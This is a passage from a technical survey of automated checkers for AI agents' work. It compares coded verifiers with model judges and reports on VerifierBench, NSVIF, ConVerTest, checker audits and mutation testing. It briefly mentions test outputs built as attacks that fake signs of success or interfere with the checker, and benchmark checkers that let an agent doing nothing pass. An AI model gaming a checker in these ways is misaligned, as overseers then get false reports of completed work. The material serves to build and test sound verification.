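| NSVIF without checking code | 81 (9.9%) | 49 (6.0%) | 84.0% |
| Full NSVIF | 23 (2.8%) | 18 (2.2%) | 94.8% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of passed outputs that are correct and the share of correct outputs that pass. A lenient judge can get a misleadingly high F1. On this benchmark, a judge that passed every output would score 64.6%, so the plain judge's 69.1% is barely better than no checking. The difference between the judges is clearer when wrong and correct outputs are counted separately. The plain judge rejected 19% of the wrong outputs and accepted 99% of the correct ones, while NSVIF rejected 95% of the wrong outputs and accepted 95% of the correct ones.

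The fourth row separates the effect of the code from the effect of splitting up the instruction. In that variant, the model still wrote a Z3 program but judged every constraint itself. It scored 14.9 F1 points higher than the plain judge, and using code for checks added another 10.8. The optimized prompt mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

The test favored code. The researchers made the wrong texts by leaving one logical constraint out of the instruction, so a Python program could detect nearly all of the failures. They also used Python programs to label the texts on the logical constraints, but checked tone and topic by hand in only 10% of the texts. The code would have contributed little if the wrong texts had failed on tone instead.

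The plain judge was also weak. It wrote about seven tokens (word fragments) per case, too few to count anything, and GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts. With DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, the judge reached 76.9%, and NSVIF's lead shrank to 7 points. All these models are now old, and a current judge that could run a word counter might do much better, though it would then be using code for the countable part.

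With GPT-4.1, NSVIF also used about 130 million input tokens over the 820 cases, roughly 160 times as many as the plain judge. A developer who checks many outputs against the same instruction could write the programs once and reuse them, but NSVIF's programs can't be reused because each one contains the text it checks.

### Where NSVIF's errors came from

That design also caused most of the errors. The prompt requires the model to paste the text into the checking program, and in all 23 false passes GPT-4.1 changed the text as it did so. The Python code correctly passed the changed version, but the original did not meet the instruction. For example, if a text had too few words, GPT-4.1 could add the missing words while pasting it into the word counter.

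Su and colleagues also traced the 18 false rejections. Twelve came from the model judge's errors on semantic constraints. In four cases the system could not produce working code, and the judge that took over was wrong. One came from a constraint the model invented during extraction, and one from another altered text. So none of the 41 errors came from a program that ran on the right text and reached the wrong answer. The constraints were simple, though, and code that has to interpret a database can go wrong in more ways.

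An easy way to prevent altered texts is to have a model write a function that takes the output as an argument, and have an ordinary program load the output from its file and pass it to the function. The travel checker works this way, since no model handles `before` and `after`. If this change had prevented all 24 errors from altered texts and introduced no new ones, NSVIF would have been wrong in 17 of the 820 cases, or about 2%.

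Sorting the constraints was a much bigger problem for a small model. GPT-4o-mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions, but in 508 it misclassified at least one. It often classified the topic constraint as logical, so its code tested whether a word such as "education" appeared in the text. With this model, NSVIF accepted only 24.5% of the correct texts. Its F1 was 37.3%, against 66.6% for the same model as a plain judge. Neither method would be much use with this model. NSVIF was more accurate, at 60.4% against 54.1%, but only because the judge passed almost everything.

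GPT-4o, a stronger model, sometimes missed details of a constraint, such as the instruction to ignore title lines when counting words, so it wrote code for a slightly different rule. A developer can catch both kinds of mistake by reading the plan, which is shorter than the code and states what the code should do.

### Coded checks on desktop software

The evidence in NSVIF is a short text that the judge can read in full, but agents that operate software leave behind a state that a judge may not be able to see. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared coded checks with a model judge on such work. People assessed an agent's completed runs on 120 desktop tasks, then the coded checks and the judge scored the same runs using the same checklist. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the relevant steps and examined the screenshots from them. The coded checks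 matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while the judge matched it on 95. On individual checklist items, the coded checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge did so 92.2% of the time.

In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to put "alpha" and "beta" in adjacent cells but typed both words into one cell. The screenshot looked almost right, but code that opened the workbook could read the contents of each cell. In another task, an error message had scrolled out of view in a terminal window.

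An agent, not a person, wrote the checks that Wei and colleagues call "hard-coded". For each of 33 applications, it worked out where the program keeps its data, wrote functions to read and check that data, and tested them on the running program. The functions were reusable and went through a round of repair that depended on a model judge. The comparison therefore covers generated checkers, but not ones that a model wrote in a single attempt for a new request.

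For the repair, an agent carried out 450 simple tasks, and both the code and a judge assessed each run. They disagreed on 159 runs. The code was at fault in 76 of these, and the system repaired 68 of them. On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the code's agreement with those verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1% after the repairs, compared with 79% for the judge. Comparison with the judge therefore helped improve the code even though the judge was less accurate. Since the code was at fault in about half of the disagreements, a developer who finds one should inspect the checker as well as the agent's work.

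One of the repairs was to a checker that looked for data in the wrong place. An agent had to import three photographs into darktable, a photo program, and then tag and rate them. The judge found all ten criteria met, but the checker failed the four that concerned tags because it looked for them in one database file, while the current version of darktable stores them in another. The query produced a missing-table error, which the checker reported as a fail. If it had reported "undecided" instead, the developer would have known at once that the problem was in the checker.

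The benchmark used for the comparison also excludes 17 generated tasks, each with at least one criterion that code is poorly suited to check. In a diagram, for instance, code can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the right boxes. The 113 matches therefore show how well code does on criteria it can check, but a real user's request may contain others.

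### Choosing code, a judge or both

These results suggest using code to check a criterion if the request defines what counts as correct and the checker can read the evidence directly. Dates, totals, file formats and database records usually meet both conditions. Any tolerance must be tight enough to catch real errors, and the developer should be able to name an output that the code must pass and one that it must fail.

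A judge should handle checks that require interpretation, such as those for tone, topic or the appearance of a diagram. A long keyword list in the code is a sign that the check needs a judge. GPT-4o-mini's test for "education" and the retail checker that did not recognize headphones as an office item both had this problem. The judge should get the evidence, not just the agent's account of it.

Some criteria need both code and a judge because code can check only part of them. Suppose the travel user also asks the agent to explain any refund the airline refuses. Code can find the refused refunds in the booking system and check that the agent's message mentions each booking number. A judge can then compare the agent's explanation with the reason the airline recorded. The criterion is met only if both checks pass.

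### Splitting a judge's question

Where a judge is necessary, narrower questions may make it more accurate. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested this on agents' attempts at command-line tasks. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw and scored two attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. They replaced a general question about correctness with three narrower ones: whether the attempt met all the requirements, whether the final output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. With any one of these questions, the judge scored the successful attempt higher in 75.2–76.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging the three scores raised this to 78.3%.

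The gain of two or three points is much smaller than the 14.9 points in NSVIF's variant without code, but the tasks were very different. NSVIF's instructions were lists of separate constraints, and a judge could easily overlook one. Whether a command-line task succeeded often depends on a fact that is hard to establish however the developer words the question. Asking the same question 16 times and averaging the scores brought a similar gain, from 74.7% to 77.5%. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to biases that the repeated answers share.

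They also changed how the judge calculates its score. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely score, while their method averages all the possible scores, weighted by probability. If the model gives 4 a 60% probability and 5 a 40% probability, the result is 4.4 instead of 4. This removes ties, which occurred in 26.7% of comparisons with the ordinary judge.

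Breaking a tie can favor the wrong attempt. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. In the correct attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the outputs, while in the other it never made that comparison on the real database. In 100 repetitions, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale favored the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With weighted averages on a 20-point scale, the judge favored the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. The second method is better for a developer who must choose one attempt, although the first never favored the wrong one.

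The method ranks attempts rather than passing or failing them. Averaging the three scores suits ranking, but in a pass/fail check it would let good formatting make up for an unmet requirement. A developer who wants a pass/fail verdict should keep the narrow questions and require a pass on each one. Computing the weighted scores also requires the model's probabilities, which the public interfaces of several leading models do not provide.

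## How often generated checkers judge correctly

Researchers measure how often a checker is right by running it on outputs whose correctness they already know. *VerifierBench* (Yin et al., October 2026) tested checkers written by 19 models this way. The best model, GPT-6-astra, wrote checkers that rejected 95% of the wrong outputs but accepted only 67% of the correct ones. Every other model's checkers also rejected wrong outputs more reliably than they accepted correct ones.

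### How VerifierBench works

The benchmark's 222 tasks come from six existing agent benchmarks. An audit removed another 45 tasks because their official checkers or answer keys had faults.

| Task type | Tasks | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | 95 | 734 | 2,214 |
| State | 80 | 642 | 769 |
| Code | 47 | 190 | 444 |
| Total | 222 | 1,566 | 3,427 |

In a tool-call task, the agent must call the right functions with the right arguments. In a state task, it works in a simulated environment, such as a shop or a bank, and usually changes records there. In a code task, it repairs an open-source program.

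The correct outputs include one reference solution for each task, 840 variants with cosmetic changes, and 504 solutions that use a different implementation or route. Among the wrong outputs, 2,629 are ordinary errors, such as unfinished work, a missing step, a slightly wrong value, or an unwanted side effect. The other 798 are attacks, which exploit a gap in the checks, fake the signs of success, or interfere with the checker.

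The model writing a checker gets only what an agent solving the task would get, plus the output format. It has 90 minutes per task and no access to the 4,993 test cases.

Yin and colleagues compute each checker's acceptance and rejection rates on its own task, average both rates over all tasks, and combine them:

score = acceptance rate + rejection rate − 100

The score is balanced accuracy (the mean of the acceptance rate for correct outputs and the rejection rate for incorrect ones), rescaled so that a useless checker scores 0. It equals the sum of the two rates minus 100, so an acceptance rate of 80% and a rejection rate of 90% give a score of 70. A checker that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses at random scores 0. A perfect checker scores 100, and one that always crashes scores −100. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because a checker that rejected everything would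 be right on 69% of the cases.

### Results for 19 models

Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1, acceptance rates from 21.1% to 70.2%, and rejection rates from 79.2% to 96.3%. The table shows the top three models, the one with the highest rejection rate, and the bottom two:

| Model | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate | Score | Attacks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 7.4% |
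| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 14.2 | 4.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 3.7% |

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-terra have almost the same score, but Kimi K3's checkers accepted more than four times as many wrong outputs, while GPT-5.6-terra's rejected many more correct ones. Crashes and timeouts explain only part of the low acceptance rates, since every model's checkers explicitly failed most of the correct outputs that they did not pass.

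The type of task made a large difference:

| Task type | Mean acceptance rate | Mean rejection rate | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6-sol) |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

On state tasks, no model's checkers accepted even half of the correct outputs. On tool-call tasks, eight of the 19 models had the opposite bias and accepted correct outputs more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. On code tasks, acceptance varied widely around the average, from 79.5% for Kimi K3 to 0% for GPT-5.1. Rankings also differed between task types, so a developer cannot choose a model for one type of check by its score on another. Kimi K2.6, for example, came third on tool-call tasks but scored −5.6 on state tasks, which is lower than a checker would score by failing every output.

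### Most false rejections come from all-reject checkers

Most checkers accept either all correct outputs for their task or none, so an acceptance rate of 67% doesn't mean that each checker rejects about a third of them. Yin and colleagues ran GPT-6-astra separately to study its behavior in detail. In one of these runs, 123 of the model's 222 checkers accepted every correct output, 76 accepted none, and 23 accepted some but not all.

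All but one of the 76 were all-reject checkers, which rejected every output in the test, right or wrong. These 75 checkers produced 551 of the run's 587 false rejections (94%). For the nine models with suitable records from the main test, this share ranged from 88% to 96%.

All-reject checkers also inflate the rejection rate, since each one rejects every wrong output. Excluding them would leave 147 checkers in that run, with an acceptance rate of about 97% and a rejection rate of about 92%. GPT-6-astra's checkers therefore seemed strict because a minority of them were broken, while the others were slightly too lenient.

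Part of this concentration comes from how the researchers built the test cases. More than half of the correct outputs are cosmetic variants, so the correct outputs for a task often share one approach, and a single mistaken condition in a checker can reject them all. The same checker might still accept a correct output that took another approach. Unusual solutions were not the main problem, though, since GPT-6-astra's checkers rejected nearly a third of the reference solutions in the main test. They accepted 69% of the reference solutions, 68% of the cosmetic variants and 57% of the alternative solutions.

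For the same reason, a low false-pass rate can be misleading. On state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's checkers passed none of the attacks but accepted only 23% of the correct outputs. On code tasks, checkers from 17 of the 19 models passed 0.0% of attacks, yet their scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9. On tool-call tasks, checkers accepted more outputs in general, including more attacks. Claude Opus 4.8's checkers accepted 92% of the correct outputs there, but also passed 31% of the attacks.

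In one tool-call task, some checkers rejected correct outputs and others accepted wrong ones. The agent had to change the location in a user's profile and keep the name and email address. GPT-5.6-sol's checker could not parse the profile text, so it rejected all six correct outputs along with all 18 wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8's checker accepted all six correct outputs, but it also accepted 12 of the 18 wrong ones because it did not properly check that the name and email address were unchanged. Kimi K3's checker tested those fields and made only two mistakes.

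### How one missing tool failed nine correct solutions

The banking checker with the incomplete list of permitted tools went wrong on a task to submit a credit-card application for a customer and record the reason for closing an account. GPT-6-astra wrote the checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness.

The model had left the query for past disputes off its list, although it was read-only and on the public list of tools. The checker treated any unlisted call as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and returned a fail.

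GPT-6-astra then tested its draft on a solution it believed to be correct. This solution did not include the dispute query, so it could not expose the omission. The test still failed, because the checker needed another run of the environment to replay the solution and the model had used up its 20 permitted runs. In its closing message, the model acknowledged that it had not finished testing the checker on correct solutions.

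In the hidden test, the checker rejected the nine correct solutions before it read any records. A larger budget would probably not have helped, because the model's own solution might then have passed and made the model more confident in a checker that was still wrong. In another harness, GPT-6-astra wrote a checker for a neighboring task that omitted the same query and also rejected all nine correct solutions.

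### Two faults in self-testing

Yin and colleagues examined 16 checkers with unjustified checks to find out why the models' own tests had not revealed those checks. They found two faults, each in eight of the checkers.

In one code task, GPT-6-astra wrote a checker for repairs to Django, a web framework. The checker rejected any repair that changed a file named `__init__.py`, although such files can contain ordinary program code. The model tested the checker only on a repair to a different file, `query.py`, and fixed several technical problems until the correct repair passed and the incorrect one failed. But all four correct repairs in the hidden test changed an `__init__.py` file, so the checker rejected them all.

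In another harness, the same model wrote a checker that protected the test files, allowed changes to the program and then ran the program's tests. It accepted all four correct repairs. Both checkers rejected all ten wrong ones, so the first checker's ban on `__init__.py` did not help on these cases. The second run had also tested its checker only on changes to `query.py`, so it succeeded because the checks were better, not because the model had tested the checker better.

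To expose an unjustified check, a test has to vary something that the task permits. More tests of the same kind would not have found the problem, and neither would tests with wrong outputs. A wrong output may break a real requirement as well as the unjustified check, so rejecting it does not show that the check is justified. In a DNA-analysis task, for example, an optional argument defaulted to "insertion". Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a checker that treated a missing argument as an empty value, and its own tests always supplied the argument. The checker rejected four of the nine correct solutions, all four of which had left the argument out.

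For eight checkers, the model tried at least one solution that it believed to be correct but never saw the complete checker pass one. These include the banking checker and the retail checkers that did not count headphones as an office item. The eight checkers later rejected all 72 correct outputs they received. The models acknowledged the incomplete testing in all eight closing messages, so a developer who read them would have been warned.

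### Effects of the agent software and reasoning effort

All 19 models wrote their checkers in a common harness called Pi. Several also used other harnesses, including the one from their own developer:

| Model | Score in Pi | Score in the developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 66.2 (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.7 | 50.7 (Gemini CLI) |
| GPT-6-astra | 62.1 | 58.0 (Codex) |
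| GPT-5.6-sol | 52.9 | 26.2 (Codex) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 5.0 (Gemini CLI) |

The score of 66.2 was the best of all 36 combinations of model and harness. No harness improved every model that used it. The largest change was GPT-5.6-sol's loss of about 27 points in Codex, about the same as the gap between first and twelfth place in the common harness. The harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and settings, so the scores do not show which difference matters. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 ran with extended thinking in Claude Code, but without it in the Pi runs whose records list this setting.

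*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that success depended on the harness. It tested agents that wrote static-analysis checkers, which search source code for a type of defect without running it, and ran each combination of model and harness three times. Kimi-K3 succeeded on 38.7% of the tasks in one harness and 24.3% in another. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model in two harnesses, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the best in the third. Developers therefore have reason to test the exact combination they plan to use.

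Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high hardly changed its overall score, which rose by 0.5 points in Pi and fell by 1.3 in Claude Code. Its checkers improved on code tasks, by 3.8 points in Pi and 1.4 in Claude Code, but got worse on state tasks, by 5.4 and 3.6. On tool-call tasks in Pi, the high-effort checkers accepted 63 more correct outputs but also accepted 128 wrong ones that the low-effort checkers had rejected.

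The limit of 20 runs per task may explain the poorer results on state tasks. In Pi, the model exceeded this limit on four of the 127 state and code tasks at low effort and on 77 at high effort. On 30 of the 32 customer-service tasks, the high-effort model used all its runs before it wrote the first version of the checker, so it had none left for testing.

### Limits of the benchmark

The researchers constructed the wrong outputs, for example by removing a required step or changing a value. Real agents also fail in other ways, such as by misreading the request, and a model that writes a checker might misread the request in the same way. Checkers may therefore reject a smaller share of wrong outputs in ordinary use than they did in this test.

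Yin and colleagues had each combination of model and harness write only one checker per task. They ran these checkers three times on state and code tasks but did no significance tests. A gap as small as the one between Claude Opus 4.8 (54.0) and Kimi K3 (53.4) could easily be chance.

The explanations are less certain than the scores. The 16 checkers are not a random sample, so the count of eight for each of the two self-testing faults does not show how common those faults are. Nearly all the detailed records come from GPT-6-astra. The researchers identified the causes by reading the code and did not confirm them by removing the suspect condition and rerunning the checker.

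Some false rejections also came from gaps in the instructions. In one task, the correct outputs were programs that began with import statements. The instructions did not fully describe the programs' format, and one checker rejected any program with an import. A developer could avoid this problem by giving the model a real example of the checker's input.

### The share of generated tests that are valid

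A generated software test is a small checker with a fixed input and an expected result. Researchers usually call a test valid if a known correct program passes it, so an invalid test falsely rejects a correct program. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) measured validity on two sets of Python problems. Three models wrote tests from the problem descriptions, without seeing any solution. When the models wrote each test in one step, 35–70% of the tests were valid, depending on the model and the problems.

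These rates are for single tests, but a suite normally fails a program if any test fails. If 70% of tests were valid and errors were independent, a suite of five would accept a correct program only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Errors probably cluster on hard problems, though, so some suites would be entirely valid and others would contain many invalid tests.

The researchers raised validity with a procedure called ConVerTest:

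1. The model writes the outline of a test, with an input but no expected result.
2. It completes the outline several times, and a program keeps the most common version.
3. Separately, the model writes several solutions and revises each one by asking and answering questions about possible faults.
4. As in *CodeT*, a program groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests.
5. Each group's score is the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of solutions. The program keeps only the tests that a solution from the best group passes.

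Voting on the expected result raised validity to 51–77%, and the last step raised it to 84–91% while keeping 89–96% of the valid tests. The final suites caught 55–85% of the faults that a program had planted in correct solutions, at most two percentage points less than before the filtering. The procedure thus removed many false rejections with little loss in fault detection, but a fair number of wrong programs would still have passed.

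Annotators sorted 100 invalid tests by cause. The most common cause, at 28%, was that the test required behavior that was not in the description. Others were a wrong function call (19%), a misunderstanding of what the program should do (15%) and a misreading of an edge case (12%). In another 12%, the description was ambiguous or incomplete.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), between 7% and 78% of the LLM-generated suites ran, depending on the configuration, compared with 82% of the human-written ones.

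### Rules for every valid input

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a harder task than giving one expected result. The models had to write rules that decide whether any input is valid and any output correct. The benchmark has 2,494 self-contained programming problems and 500 issues from real software repositories. For the self-contained problems, the wrong outputs came from faulty solutions that other models had written, so they are closer to real mistakes than those in *VerifierBench*.

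A set of rules succeeded only if it accepted every correct case and rejected every wrong one. The best success rates were 47.0% on the self-contained problems, for GPT-5-mini, and 20.2% on the repository issues, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also reported the average share of cases that each model's rules judged correctly. The two methods give very different impressions of the same rules, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show:

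| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rules that got every case right | Average share of cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained problems, correct cases | 88.1% | 94.8% |
| Self-contained problems, wrong cases | 52.8% | 94.3% |
| Repository issues, correct cases | 30.8% | 58.1% |
| Repository issues, wrong cases | 53.0% | 53.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the first column of numbers that the rules are too loose for self-contained problems and too strict for repositories. The second column only weakly supports this conclusion. On the self-contained problems, the rules handled correct and wrong cases almost equally well, but about half of the rules accepted at least one wrong case. For the repository issues, each set of rules was run on about 123 tests of correct behavior and only three of wrong behavior, so it had many more chances to reject correct behavior than to accept wrong behavior. The drop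 from about 94% to between 54% and 58% is much better evidence that repositories are harder for models.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet could fix 77% of the repository issues but wrote successful rules for only about 20% of them. Rules are harder to write because they must accept every correct repair, not just one. Missing imports and undefined names caused 33% of this model's failures. Another 35% came from rules that were too strict or depended on details of one implementation. For example, one rule required a result to be an array or a physical quantity and rejected an ordinary decimal number.

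### Where the measurements agree

Generated checkers often give wrong verdicts even when their code runs. *QTestBench* (Terki, Innan and colleagues, 2026) had five models write tests for quantum programs. On one set of challenges, all of GPT-5.4's test suites ran, but they accepted 84% of the correct programs and rejected 71% of the wrong ones. In *CheckerBench*, 78% of the static-analysis checkers compiled and 74% distinguished the defective version of a program from the repaired one, although the agents writing them had seen the repair. Only 32% met all the requirements, which included few false alarms on other code and good scores from a model judge.

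Checkers also repeatedly make errors by enforcing conditions that the task didn't request. These conditions explain the unjustified checks in *VerifierBench*, the largest group of invalid tests in ConVerTest and many of the overly strict rules in *CodeSpecBench*. Checkers are less accurate when the verdict depends on a database or a large repository than when it depends on a short function or a list of tool calls.

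Measurements differ on whether generated checkers are generally too strict. In *QTestBench*, Gemini 3 Pro's suites accepted 96% of the correct programs and rejected only 67% of the wrong ones, while DeepSeek V3.2's accepted 47% and rejected 75%. The test's design favored acceptance, because a third of the suites checked only that a program loaded and contained the right functions, and because the researchers chose as the reference for each challenge the human solution that had passed the most generated tests.

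A model judge can be lenient on the kind of task where coded checkers are strictest. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), a judge read up to the last eight messages of retail conversations, without access to the database. It accepted 76 of 92 correct runs (83%) and rejected 83 of 137 wrong ones (61%). That gives a score of 43 by the formula in *VerifierBench*, compared with 34.6 for the best coded checkers on state tasks. The tasks and the wrong outputs were different, so this does not show that the judge was better. But a developer who replaces such a judge with untested checkers may get fewer false passes and many more false rejections.

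## Testing a checker before relying on it

A checker is a program, so a developer can test it on outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. In the GPT-6-astra run that Yin and colleagues studied in detail, testing the checkers on just one correct output per task would have exposed all 76 that accepted no correct outputs.

### The tests, in order

For the travel request, the procedure has six steps:

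1. Run the checker on a correct output. The developer can cancel the two March bookings in a test account, write the spreadsheet by hand and save a copy of both. The checker must pass this output.
2. Run it on permitted variants, such as a CSV file, dates in the form "3 March", or a run in which the agent also looked up the April booking. All of these must pass.
3. Run it on outputs that each break one requirement. All must fail, and for the right reason.
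4. Run it on the untouched starting state, with both March bookings active and no file. The overall verdict must be a fail, although the criterion about other bookings should pass, since nothing has changed.
5. Trace every condition in the code to the request, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment.
6. Withhold some evidence, for example by disconnecting the booking database. The result must be undecided.

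The easiest way to get the broken outputs for the third step is to make small edits to the saved correct one:

| Edit | Criterion that should fail |
|---|---|
| Set one March booking back to "confirmed" | 1. Both March bookings are cancelled |
| Move the April trip to May | 2. No other booking has changed |
| Change one refund in the file and adjust the total to match | 3. The refunds match the booking system |
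| Cut the file off halfway so that it no longer opens | 4. The file opens as a spreadsheet |
| Swap the two refund rows | 5. The rows are in date order |
| Change the total by one dollar | 6. The last row holds the correct total |

An output with several faults is a weaker test, because the checker may catch one and miss the rest. The damaged file is an exception, since the checks on its contents cannot run and should be undecided.

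The expected verdicts can also be wrong. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that operate computers, ran its checker once on ten new cases, and two verdicts differed from the expected ones. In one case, an edit to a record made a second check fail because the agent's report no longer matched the record. The checker was right to report this failure, which was missing from the list of expected verdicts. The other mismatch came from a fault in the program that made the edits.

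Some edits are harmless. For Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *Veritas* produced 133 altered results by cutting reference scripts short or corrupting output files. The official tests accepted 44 of them. A test may accept an altered result because the test is too lenient or because the edit left the result correct, so a person has to review each accepted result.

Obviously damaged outputs are easy for a checker to reject. In the first audit in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the checker rejected conspicuous changes, so the researchers built a harder audit. On its 1,200 new cases, the checker disagreed with the expected verdict nine times. Six of those nine cases were valid outputs that divided a surface into different pieces but kept the same shape.

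Reading the checker's code is a good way to find subtle edits. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), an audit of two agent benchmarks, the researchers wrote every edit after reading the code. They acknowledge that their results partly reflect where they looked, so the method is better for finding holes than for estimating how common they are.

The environment needs a reset before each test. In one task that Yin and colleagues describe, an agent had to send a movie recommendation. GPT-6-astra tested its checker on a correct recommendation and then on a wrong one, and both passed. The model found that state from the first test was still there during the second. After it added a reset, the wrong recommendation failed.

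For each line of the checker that can return "fail", the developer should find the sentence that requires that condition, and remove the condition if there is none. This tracing is necessary because tests cover only what their author thought to vary. Yin and colleagues suggest deriving two tests from each requirement, one that changes something it permits and one that violates it. Tests derived from the checker's code instead could repeat its mistakes.

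### Mutation testing

A developer can also test the tests by deliberately adding a mistake to the checker. This technique, called mutation testing, dates from the 1970s. The developer changes one condition in the checker and reruns the tests. If no verdict changes, the tests would have missed the same mistake had the model made it.

For example, the corrected function for the second travel criterion ignores only the field `last_viewed`. A developer could add a second field:

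```python
IGNORED = {"last_viewed", "departure_date"}
```

| Test output | Original checker | Changed checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Pass | Pass |
| April booking cancelled | Fail | Fail |
| April trip moved to May | Fail | Pass |

With only the first two outputs, the tests would not reveal the change. The third output does, so it belongs in the test set.

Sometimes a verdict stays the same because another condition rejects the same output. For instance, if the checker also compared the total number of travel days in April, it would still reject the moved trip. In such cases, Yin and colleagues disable the other condition in both versions of the checker and compare them again. They don't count a crash as a detected change.

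### The Verifier4Verifier audit

Yin and colleagues used mutation testing in Verifier4Verifier, their audit of the official checkers and test outputs for *VerifierBench*. It has six checks:

1. *Replay.* Run the official checker on every test output and compare its verdict with the intended one.
2. *Repeatability.* Run it again from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.
3. *Provenance.* Link every recorded verdict to the exact test output and version of the checker that produced it. Otherwise, a developer who edits the checker may rely on results from the old version.
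4. *Consistent labels.* Within a task, two test outputs that give the checker identical information must not have opposite labels, since no checker could get both right.
5. *Trivial baselines.* The test outputs must expose three useless checkers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. Exposing the last one takes a permitted variant.
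6. *Mutation testing.* Change one condition in the official checker. At least one test output must then get a different verdict.

The researchers resolved disagreements by going back to the task's requirements. The 222 tasks in the final benchmark passed all six checks, including 1,410 separate mutations. The labels could still be wrong, because a checker and its test outputs can be based on the same misreading of a task.

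The audit excluded 45 of the original 267 tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks excluded | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 35 | The program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | The checker took a browser crash or timeout as a sign that a web page was safe |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | Repeated runs of a valid solution got opposite verdicts |
| BFCL (function calling) | 5 | The answer key and the task's rules disagreed about leaving out default arguments |
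| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 3 | The program misread test output and gave full credit to an empty report |

These exclusions removed every Terminal-Bench task in the collection. In both the skipped tests and the browser failures, the checker marked a check as passed when it had never run. The sixth step of the procedure, withholding evidence, is meant to reveal this error. The SWE-bench fault let a solution that changed nothing pass. Testing the checker on the untouched starting state would catch that fault.

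*Veritas* found more faults of this kind in 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. In 24 airline tasks, the reference solution does not change the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. In 23 of these, the checker checked nothing else, so doing nothing earned full marks. For such tasks, the developer needs evidence from the conversation, because a correct agent also leaves the database unchanged.

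On another 33 tasks, the checker rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, such as a run with one step missing or one value slightly off. On these tasks it caught an average of 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skipped a required step would have passed about half the time.

### Searching for checkers with labeled outputs

A developer who has many graded outputs for one kind of task can also use them to improve the checkers. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, present a method that searches for a small set of Python functions whose combined verdict matches the grades. It works as follows:

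1. A model reads the task description and some labeled outputs, and writes several sets of functions.
2. A program runs each set on all the labeled outputs and calculates its priority.
3. The program selects the set with the highest priority. A model call known as the critic receives its code and examples of its false passes and false rejections, ten of each. It describes the loopholes, the overly strict conditions and the redundant checks.
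4. A second call, the modifier, uses this diagnosis to write up to three revised sets, which the program adds to the collection.
5. After 20 rounds, the program returns the set with the highest F1, or the smaller set if two are tied.

The priority of a set is

priority = F1 + α√(log(1 + *T*) / (1 + *t*)) − β*k* + γ*f*

*t* is the number of times the program has selected this set for revision, *T* is the total for all sets, and *k* is the number of functions in the set. The value of *f* is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the correct outputs and rejects more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. A checker that rejects everything therefore gets no bonus. The square root favors sets that the program has rarely revised, and β*k* penalizes sets with many functions.

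Suppose α, β and γ are all 0.1, F1 runs from 0 to 1, and the program has made ten selections. One set has four functions and an F1 of 0.80, and the program has selected it four times. Its priority is 0.57 (with *f* = 1). Another set has two functions and an F1 of 0.70, and the program has selected it once. Its priority is 0.71, so the program revises it next, even though its F1 is lower.

The table gives F1 scores for checkers written by GPT-5.4. The labeled outputs came from GPT-4.1, and the last column shows how the final checkers scored on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers to the same problems. The third column gives values calculated for comparison, on the assumption that F1 is the average of one score for passes and one for failures.

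| Benchmark | Labeled outputs | Checker that fails everything | First set | After the search | On the other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 60 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 182 | 37.9 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (function calling) | 240 | 27.7 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
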